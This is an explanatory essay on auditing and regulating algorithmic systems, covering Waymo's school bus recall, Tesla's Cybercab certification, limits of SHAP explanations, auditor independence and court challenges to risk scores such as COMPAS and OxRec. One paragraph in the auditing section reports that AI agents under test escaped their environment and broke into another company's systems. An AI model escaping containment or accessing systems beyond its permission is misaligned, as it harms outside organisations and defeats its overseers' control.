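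Good evidence that each part works may not be enough to show that the whole system does. Suppose recognition, legal rules and planning each work in 99.9% of encounters with stopped school buses, and their failures are independent. All three then work in about 99.7% of encounters, so a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a day would illegally pass about three of them.

The argument may also leave something out. None of the smaller claims in the table covers a remote worker who wrongly tells a waiting car that it can go. An assessor who only checks that each document exists won't notice the omission, so the assessor's main job is to look for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is true.

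Evidence from the road should be able to overturn a safety case. If Waymo's cars still pass stopped buses after the update that NHTSA is examining, the company has to find out which of the safety case's smaller claims was wrong. Repeating the simulation that supported the update would help little.

### What an explanation of a score computes

When a model is too complicated to read, developers often add software that explains its outputs. The best-known method, SHAP, shares out the difference between a person's score and the average score among the inputs. It reveals the person's facts to the model in every possible order and records how much the expected score changes when each fact appears. A fact's SHAP value is the average of its changes. With n inputs, the value for input i is

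φᵢ = Σ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! × [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)]

A runs over every set of the other inputs, and v(A) is the average score when the model knows only the facts in A.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example in which this goes wrong, adapted here into an invented risk score. Anyone with a pending charge gets 40%. People without one get 50% if they are under 23 and 10% if they are older. The four combinations are equally common, so the average is 35%.

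A young man with a pending charge scores 40%, five points above the average. Adding the charge first raises the expected score from 35% to 40%. Adding his age first raises it to 45%, and the charge then lowers it to 40%. The SHAP value of the charge is the average of +5 and −5, which is zero, so his age gets all five points.

As long as the charge is pending, he would score 40% at any age. Only removing the charge could change his score, and that would raise it to 50%. Yet the explanation suggests that only his age matters. The SHAP calculation is correct, but it doesn't show what would change the score, which is what a defendant is likely to ask, so an explanation that looks sound can still mislead him about how the model behaves.

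*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that when inputs such as race and ZIP code are correlated, SHAP can divide the credit between them in a way that misleads people about where discrimination comes from. Equally accurate models may also rely on different facts, so when Manchanda and colleagues studied which facts mattered to Texas magistrates, they averaged over many good models instead of explaining one.

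*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and some similar methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The paper adds that once an auditor has a specific question, running the model repeatedly can work better. This is a good reason to prefer a query audit to a chart of SHAP values when both are possible.

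Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of the calculation behind SHAP, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None improved the reviewers' accuracy over no explanation, but explanations consistently raised their confidence. The cases involved risks such as fraud and unpaid credit, so judges might respond differently, but a court shouldn't assume that an explanation will help a judge find the software's mistakes.

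### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should use models simple enough to read. She says an explanation can't match a complicated model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model's decision for one person in ten, and that person may not know it.

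Rudin also finds that, contrary to common belief, readable models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data has meaningful columns, such as age and past convictions. One of her examples is a three-rule model, based on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In her work on New York's power grid, different methods performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Being able to read the results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than the choice of method did.

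Short models also reduce the risk of typing errors. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each answer wrongly, a form with 130 questions has a 73% chance of at least one mistake, while a form with nine has a 9% chance. Some of those mistakes won't change the score. A defendant can also check nine answers much more easily than 130.

This argument is strong for court scores, where complicated models have shown little advantage over simple ones, but weaker for driving. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, though she thinks engineers can still make parts of such systems readable. Current methods offer less than that. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network's output, but doesn't show how they influenced it. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for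 a single photograph.

Readable models still need someone to read them, as the Dutch probation service's seven years of faulty OxRec scores show.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors with the most access are often the least independent.

| Auditor | Example | Access | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Waymo's simulation of fatal crashes | Everything | The company decides what to publish |
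| Commissioned | Exponent's report on the Cruise crash | Company data | The company pays, and the public version is redacted |
| Independent, with the owner's files | The Dutch inspectorate | Code, documents and staff | It came seven years after the launch |
| Independent, without them | ProPublica | Public records | It couldn't see the formula |

An internal team can test software before anyone uses it, which outsiders rarely can, but its managers may ignore what it finds. An auditor hired by the company can be more candid, though it may want to be hired again. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that the audited organisation pays for most third-party algorithmic audits. Its highest grade of independence requires another party to appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have enforceable rights of access.

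*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends smaller steps that could come sooner. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. These rules would help, but the company would still be the paying client, and the paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

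When the auditor is itself a model, its independence depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it audits. Suppose one language model drafts a court order and another checks its citations, and each misses 10% of invented cases. Both will miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 5.5% if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for two models built on similar data. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* therefore treats shared models and tools as a threat to independence, much like shared management.

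### Secrecy and missing standards

Companies often refuse access because they regard the model as a trade secret. Lo Piano recounts, for example, that Northpointe would not disclose the full details of COMPAS, so outsiders still disagree about basic facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think COMPAS behaves much like a weighted sum, but Rudin disagrees.

Lo Piano summarises four arguments against full disclosure. Disclosure could leak private data, help people game the system and harm the company's business, and even experts might not understand the material. These arguments are stronger against publishing everything than against giving an auditor access. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and work on the company's premises, and some auditors will understand more than the public would. But the companies' concern has some basis. Goyal and colleagues note that people can copy a model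 or extract its training data even with only query access.

Restricted access can leave important questions unanswered. In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Such an investigation may be accurate on those questions, but readers can't judge what it would have found if the researchers had chosen the questions freely.

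There are also few agreed rules for what an audit must include. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits of how AI components work together in larger systems. Most had no external, independent auditor, and more than half of the documents didn't specify an auditor's role. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors have defined roles and required training. Without such rules, a company can call a friendly review of a few test results an audit, and a court or city that buys the system may not know what the auditor left out.

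## Who can make a company fix a driving system?

An auditor can find a fault but usually can't order the company to fix it. In the United States, NHTSA can require a recall, and each state decides which driverless cars may use its roads. In 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. Waymo changed the software within two months, but more incidents followed, and NHTSA is now examining whether the fix was adequate.

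### A correction before the recall

All 50 states require drivers to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars often stopped but drove on too early. The company explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had programmed the cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and the software then sometimes treated a waiting Waymo as an obstacle to the school bus and moved the car out of the way.

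| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | First incident that Waymo traces to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a correction |
| 17 November | The correction reaches the last affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
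| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

NHTSA opened its investigation because of a news report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its far side, near children getting off. This was the only case it had, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

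The schools had better evidence because cameras on their buses film passing vehicles. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street.

Every affected car had the new software 23 days before Waymo filed the recall. For a fleet that updates itself, a recall is mainly a formal record of the defect and the remedy. Waymo called its recall voluntary, but American law requires a company to recall a product once it decides the product has a safety defect. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, had already asked Waymo by email whether it planned a recall.

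On 20 November the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district could not force Waymo to comply, because Texas bars local governments from regulating automated vehicles.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's letter mentioned five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had written to the district about the fix. These are weak evidence that the fix failed, since some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. But by late January the district had recorded at least four more violations after the update.

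Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what should make a company stop driving when it knows its cars are breaking a traffic law. If Waymo had agreed to the district's request, it would have lost about eight hours of service each school day. It could instead have put human drivers in the cars during those hours, or kept the cars away from bus stops, much as it later kept them off roads at risk of flooding.

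### Incidents after the fix

The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the best account of a later incident. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote worker in Michigan, who answered no. The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

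The December recall concerned software that moved a car because the car seemed to be in the bus's way. In January, a car sent a request for help and a person gave the wrong answer. Waymo's correction could have worked as intended without preventing the January error.

Some of the Atlanta cases may also have had another cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates the first of the six incidents to May 2025, several months before the faulty release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled behaviour. A company can fix the defect described in its recall report and still have cars that pass stopped school buses.

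In its recall query, NHTSA is asking whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete, but it has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

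Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This and NHTSA's statement can both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. The NTSB is also examining an incident from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars committed about 1.5 violations a week in Austin, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At that rate, they would have committed about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November 2026. If no citations means no violations, the cars have improved. But a citation requires a working camera and someone to issue it, so the improvement needs checking against the districts' own footage.

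Waymo also says its cars handle school buses better than people do. It points out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, though the district has reportedly reduced the number since. School Transportation News put Waymo's total at 24 by mid-January, but the two numbers can't be compared without knowing how many stopped buses each group met. If Waymo's cars made up one in 500 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and drove as people did before that reduction, they would commit about 20 violations a year. If they made up one in 100, they would commit about 100. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had met a stopped school bus, but the answer is not public.

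The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary report in March 2026. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early 2027. The NTSB can't order Waymo to do anything, but *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) notes that transport companies typically adopt the NTSB's recommendations.

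### Selling a car without asking first

NHTSA publishes safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The agency does not approve cars before they go on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and none specifies how well software must drive. A company that installs its system in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals therefore needs no federal permission to run the car without a driver.

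Tesla's Cybercab has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard and began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into an estimated 1,000 of the cars (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026). It then sent Tesla a special order, which Lambert describes as a demand for proof under oath (*NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, 2026).

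The brakes are Tesla's hardest problem. The federal brake standard requires a foot control, and NHTSA had already said publicly that nobody could certify a car without one, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). The order's 21 questions include whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls and later removed them. The agency is also considering how far Tesla relied on the view that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

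Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox took a slower legal route than Tesla. It applied for an exemption in August 2025 and received one for commercial service in July 2026. The exemption covers parts of eight standards and caps Zoox at 2,500 vehicles a year, a limit Tesla avoided. Zoox also had to remove or cover any claim that its cars fully complied, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026).

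Tesla can reasonably argue that a brake pedal is of little use in a car with no human driver. NHTSA seems to agree in principle, because in June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for such cars. But the current standard stays in force until the agency finishes that rulemaking. The exemption process is meant to make a company show that its alternative is safe, and it loses much of that purpose if the company can decide for itself that an inconvenient standard doesn't apply.

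The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the House of Representatives in early 2026, would raise the limit to 90,000 vehicles a year and require companies to prepare a safety case. The limit was still 2,500 in September, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026).

Tesla answered the special order by an extended deadline of 30 October and asked NHTSA to keep the entire response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. The agency's chief counsel decides such requests. NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard. None of the standards covers driving past a school bus, so a car could meet all of them and still do it.

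### How a federal investigation starts

Companies must report serious crashes within days, which can lead regulators to investigate quickly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) shows that the agency opened an investigation five days later because of the mandatory report. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

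The school bus incidents involved no collisions, so crash reporting could not reveal them. A driverless car can break the same traffic law every week without anyone having to tell NHTSA, so the agency depends on journalists, schools or members of the public to report such violations.

Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a defect. On 23 September 2026 it received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones, supported by three videos from social media. The agency opened a file on 9 October and estimated that about 1,000 vehicles were involved, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*. It has not yet decided whether to open a formal investigation. The petition mentions no crashes. To support the allegation, a video would have to show the car's speed and that the lower limit applied at the time.

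Federal rules give NHTSA 120 days to grant or deny a petition, so the decision is due around 21 January 2027. The agency sometimes takes longer. It opened a file on sudden acceleration in Teslas in June 2023 and denied that petition in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*.

Once NHTSA opens an investigation, it can demand detailed records from the company. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it told Waymo to hand over video from at least 30 seconds before each school bus violation, the paths the software had planned, its predictions for other road users, and a record of any remote help. It also asked for all related software changes since March 2020. These records would show whether perception, planning or a remote worker caused an incident.

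A company that refuses to comply risks a penalty of $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum, so the daily fine alone is a weak threat to a company of Waymo's or Tesla's size. An officer who signs a false answer to a special order can face prison, which is probably a stronger reason to answer honestly.

The public sees much less than the agency does. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports that data published in November listed eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved driverless cars moving at under 8 km/h and injured nobody. The other four involved test cars with a supervising driver, one of them travelling at 85 km/h. Tesla blacked out the descriptions of what happened in these four crashes.

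After a recall, the manufacturer normally files eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, as NHTSA reminded Waymo after its first recall over freeway construction zones. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That count is useful when owners have to take their cars to a garage, but it doesn't measure whether a software update works. Waymo had updated every car before it filed the school bus recall, and NHTSA opened its query into that remedy almost a year after the update was complete.

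### What California can do

To test or deploy driverless cars in California, a company needs a permit from the DMV, which the state can restrict or suspend. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, only six days after three of them had entered a closed section near San Francisco. It found that the company's freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

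Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV decides whether to lift the ban, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. During the federal school bus investigation, by contrast, the cars kept driving while NHTSA gathered evidence.

The DMV's review may miss some problems. The November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. A company may also correct how its cars respond to cone layouts they have already misread, only for the cars to misread a new layout.

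The state can act more readily when it doesn't have to shut down a whole service. Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it impose targeted restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo could therefore keep running its city service, which provides more than half a million trips a week across its markets. A full suspension would have harmed the company and its passengers much more, so officials would have needed a stronger case for one.

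The DMV's power ends at the state line, so Waymo's decision to halt freeway rides in other states was voluntary.

The April rules also let police cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, an officer in California who stopped an empty car had no driver to ticket. Under the 2024 state law behind this change, the officer issues a notice of noncompliance, which the company has to send to the DMV. The notice is more useful as a dated, independent record of what the car did than as a punishment. Austin's schools could already issue $300 tickets, but 20 of those come to only $6,000. The schools' video and count of violations put far more pressure on Waymo than the fines did.

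### Approval before the first journey

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. An authority examines documents and tests the vehicle against the rules, and the manufacturer then certifies that each car matches the approved type. The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, but they limit each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. Soha reports that this limit still applied in November 2026, when Tesla announced plans to build a million Cybercabs a year in Germany from 2029.

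Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in regulating how cars drive after approval. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and the government can fine the company or suspend the authorisation if its vehicles drive unsafely or break traffic law. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold important safety information or give false information, which would cover the kind of incomplete disclosure that led to Cruise losing its permits. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than beating the average driver.

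Most of this was not yet in operation in 2025. The government planned that year to allow small taxi and bus services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 could bring national regulatory systems closer together. The draft required a company to have a safety management system, present a safety case and monitor its cars in use. On the usual timetable, the rules would take effect in early 2027. The EU, Britain and Japan belong to a UN treaty under which countries recognise each other's approvals. The United States belongs only to the UN forum's other treaty, which lets it keep self-certification and write its own version of the rules.

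Approving a vehicle once would not have prevented Waymo's school bus fault, because the fault arrived in a later software release. Authorities would also have to review updates. UN rules already require manufacturers to seek new approval when an update affects something the original approval covers. But Waymo's engineers had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and a reviewer might not have guessed that this would make the cars drive past school buses.

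Reviewing every update would also delay corrections. Waymo took 18 days from deciding on its fix to installing it in the last car. If a review had added 60 days and the cars had kept driving, Austin would probably have had about 13 more violations, based on the autumn rate. A sensible compromise would let companies install urgent safety corrections at once, with the authority examining them afterwards, but require approval before major changes to how the car drives.

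### Who pays when nobody is driving?

When a driverless taxi injures someone, the company that runs it is usually the obvious target of a claim. Waymo, for example, develops the software, owns the cars and operates the service, so it can't easily blame another business. In most American states, an injured person can argue that the car drove carelessly or that it was a defective product.

What an injured person has to prove depends on the kind of claim they bring. If they claim careless driving, they can compare the car's behaviour with that of a reasonable driver, who would have stopped for a red light. If they claim the product was defective, they may need experts to examine software and sensor records, which could cost more than the compensation for a broken wrist. Courts have decided few such cases involving driverless cars, so it isn't settled how far they will accept the comparison with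 a reasonable driver.

With Level 2 assistance the driver remains responsible, but the manufacturer may share the blame. In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving a car on Autopilot, although the driver had taken his eyes off the road.

Under a British Act of 2018, the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This spares the injured person much of this argument, and the insurer can much more easily afford experts. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

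The risk of large payouts in lawsuits gives companies a reason to prevent crashes, and a court can order them to disclose internal records that regulators keep confidential. But a plaintiff usually has to show an injury. Nobody was hurt in the school bus incidents, so liability law gave Waymo little direct reason to stop them.

### Checking that a remedy worked

The table compares the powers by how fast they act, what they reveal and whether anyone checks the result.

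| Power | Speed | Information | Check on the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory crash report | Days | The company's account, sometimes redacted | None |
| NHTSA investigation and recall | Weeks to years | Video and internal records, often confidential | Only if NHTSA opens a query |
| NTSB investigation | A year or more | Detailed and mostly public | Recommendations only |
| California permit restriction | Days | Evidence that the company must supply | Before the cars return |
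| Police or school citation | Days or weeks | One incident at a time | Later citations can reveal a failed fix |
| Approval before use | Before the first journey | Tests and safety documents | Depends on whether the authority reviews updates |
| Lawsuit | Years | Internal records, by court order | None |

California's restriction is the fastest option and has the best follow-up, but NHTSA can obtain more detailed information from across the country. A better system would combine the two by requiring a company that recalls its software to supply the data needed to test the fix.

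For school buses this would not take long. To show with reasonable confidence that its cars fail in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. The company says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number is 3,000, it would need ten school weeks. NHTSA could have compared Waymo's records with footage from the schools' cameras and known by about February 2026 whether the cars met that standard. It opened the recall query nine months later.

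## How can a flawed score be challenged in the justice system?

Each defendant has to challenge his own risk score. A regulator can make a manufacturer repair every car whose driving system has a safety defect, but no regulator can make courts revisit every sentence that a faulty score influenced. Challenging a score is hard if the formula is secret or the judge says the score made no difference. Eric Loomis faced both problems in the leading American case.

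### Loomis and the secret formula

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included his COMPAS scores, which were high for all three risks measured. The report also included a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. Loomis's two sentences totaled eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

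Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The table lists his claims and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's answers in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

| Claim | Answer |
|---|---|
| He couldn't check the accuracy of a score with a secret formula | He could check the answers behind the score and argue that it was wrong |
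| The score described a group, but he had a right to an individual sentence | A judge may consider group data along with other factors |
| The score took his sex into account | This makes scores more accurate, and he hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex |

The court's answer on secrecy is the least convincing. Loomis received the same copy of the scores as the judge, with 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 earlier arrests. Checking those answers could reveal wrong inputs, but not errors in the calculation. A Dutch defendant could have confirmed every answer on his OxRec form and still received a wrong score from the faulty software. OxRec's formula was at least public, while Northpointe kept the COMPAS formula secret.

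Secrecy also weakened the ruling on sex, because the court approved COMPAS's use of sex without finding out how it was used. Loomis thought COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each man with other men. Since men reoffend more often on average, the first method would tend to raise a man's score and the second to lower it.

Loomis lost, but the court restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges cannot use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

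These limits are hard to reconcile with one use the court allows, which is diverting low-risk offenders from prison. Suppose two men have committed the same crime and have similar records, and a judge would normally send both to prison. If she diverts one because of his low score, the other man's higher score is the reason only he goes to prison.

The court also required every report with a COMPAS score to carry these warnings:

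- The company has kept the weights and the calculation secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The scores compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation for Wisconsin.
- The developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

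A judge who reads this list learns that a score may be wrong, but not by how much. If a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10, the judge can't tell from the warning about minorities whether to treat the score as a 7 or a 5. The warnings don't help the defendant test the score either. Ugwudike, in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, argues that secrecy denies defendants the chance to rebut their scores. She adds that even open software takes money and technical skill to audit, so publishing a formula would do little for a defendant whose lawyer can't afford an expert.

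One of the judges, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that a sentencing court must put its reasoning about such a tool on the record (Abrahamson, in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*). This would help an appeal court see what part the score had played. But Loomis's sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. That may well be true, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. Still, people are bad at telling how much a number has influenced them. Few defendants will win a challenge if a judge's later assurance is enough to defeat it.

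In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) accept that Loomis may have received the same sentence without COMPAS, but argue that its use still wronged him. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017.

### When secrecy did not win

Rubel and colleagues describe an employment dispute in which a court was less accepting of secret scoring. Houston's school district rated teachers with a company's private formula and dismissed some who scored low. The federal court found that this violated the teachers' right to fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district had also refused to correct known mistakes, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and could alter everyone else's score.

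An important difference between the cases is that the Houston court found that the scores were the only basis for the dismissals, while Loomis's judge gave other reasons. Still, it is uncomfortable that the teachers received more protection against a secret formula than a man facing prison did.

Courts can also let a defendant's experts examine secret software without making it public. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of a private DNA-analysis program under a confidentiality order. A similar order for COMPAS would have let Loomis's expert test the calculation without revealing it to Northpointe's competitors.

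### Ewert and the duty to check

In Canada, Jeffrey Ewert won part of his case without proving that any of his scores was wrong. Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences. He objected to five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, because researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The results can affect an inmate's security level, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted absences, according to Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*.

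A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about offenders accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that this duty covers the results of risk tools. They found that the service had broken the law because it had known for years about concerns that the tools were culturally biased, yet kept using them without doing feasible research to check them. The two dissenting judges thought the statute required only accurate record-keeping, so the service would comply if it copied a test score into the file correctly, even if the test was unsuitable.

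The majority's reading is better for prisoners because it makes the agency do the checking, and inmates can't run validation studies themselves. Wisconsin had no local validation of COMPAS either, but the only result there was a warning on the report.

Ewert won only a declaration that the service had broken its duty, not a new assessment or an earlier release. His constitutional claims failed because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous inmates. The ruling also rests on a specific statute, so it does little to help prisoners in places without a similar one.

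Cases like this are rare. Hill and Wolfe, in *Ewert v. Canada*, observe that the prison system is so opaque that outsiders see this kind of decision-making only through litigation. Habeas corpus, in which a court reviews whether a detention is lawful, may be a faster route. Leitch, in *The Constitutionality of Classification*, discusses it as a remedy for prisoners placed at a higher security level partly because of a 12-item scale. It would address the prisoner's own situation, whereas Ewert's declaration concerned the service's general practice.

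### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk and puts duties on the organisations that build and use such systems, so that protection doesn't depend entirely on someone going to court.

| Use in the justice system | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned |
| Estimating the risk of reoffending as part of a wider assessment | High-risk |
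| Assessing the reliability of evidence for the police or prosecutors | High-risk |
| Helping a judge research the law or apply it to the facts | High-risk |
| Administrative work, such as removing names from published rulings | Not high-risk |

High-risk systems are legal, but organisations have to manage the risks, use suitable data, document how the systems work, keep logs and provide human oversight. The systems must also be accurate, robust and secure. Several of these duties address what went wrong with OxRec. A data review should have raised doubts about using old Swedish prison records, and accuracy tests on the finished software could have exposed the swapped formulas.

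The bans have applied since February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for justice tools and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

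Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that OxRec is a high-risk system, but that most of the Act's duties will not apply to it until 2 August 2030. The Act gives public authorities extra time for systems already in use, so OxRec, whose formula had been wrong for seven years, has a later deadline than a new system would.

An older system loses the extra time if its design changes significantly, so the duties might apply earlier if the probation service refits OxRec to Dutch data or removes the disputed questions about income and neighbourhood. This gives the service a reason to keep the old formula, although the rule is sensible for most software.

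### Is a formula from the 1970s artificial intelligence?

The probation service argued that OxRec isn't an AI system, because it doesn't keep learning while in use. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid correctly replied that the Act allows an AI system to adapt after launch but doesn't require it.

The harder issue is whether a tool infers from its inputs how to produce an output such as a prediction, as the Act's definition of an AI system requires. OxRec's weights come from Cox regression, a statistical method developed in the 1970s to estimate how long patients would survive. The inspectorate counts this as machine learning because software calculated the weights from the records of Swedish prisoners whose later offences were known. It reached the opposite conclusion about Static-99R and the two related tools for sexual offences because people had devised their scoring rules.

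Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, doubt that the line is so clear. With Cox regression, researchers decide in advance which facts to include and how they combine, and the software estimates only the weights. A neural network can also find combinations itself, such as a separate risk group of young people with many convictions. This difference might be a reason to leave OxRec out, but computer scientists routinely use the term machine learning for the simple method behind many spam filters, which also estimates weights within a fixed structure.

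The case for excluding Static-99R looks even weaker. Its developers chose the factors most closely associated with sexual reoffending in their data and gave each a fixed number of points, so the data shaped that formula too. Bijlsma and colleagues think the Act's exception for rules written by people was probably meant for simple software, such as a program that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month.

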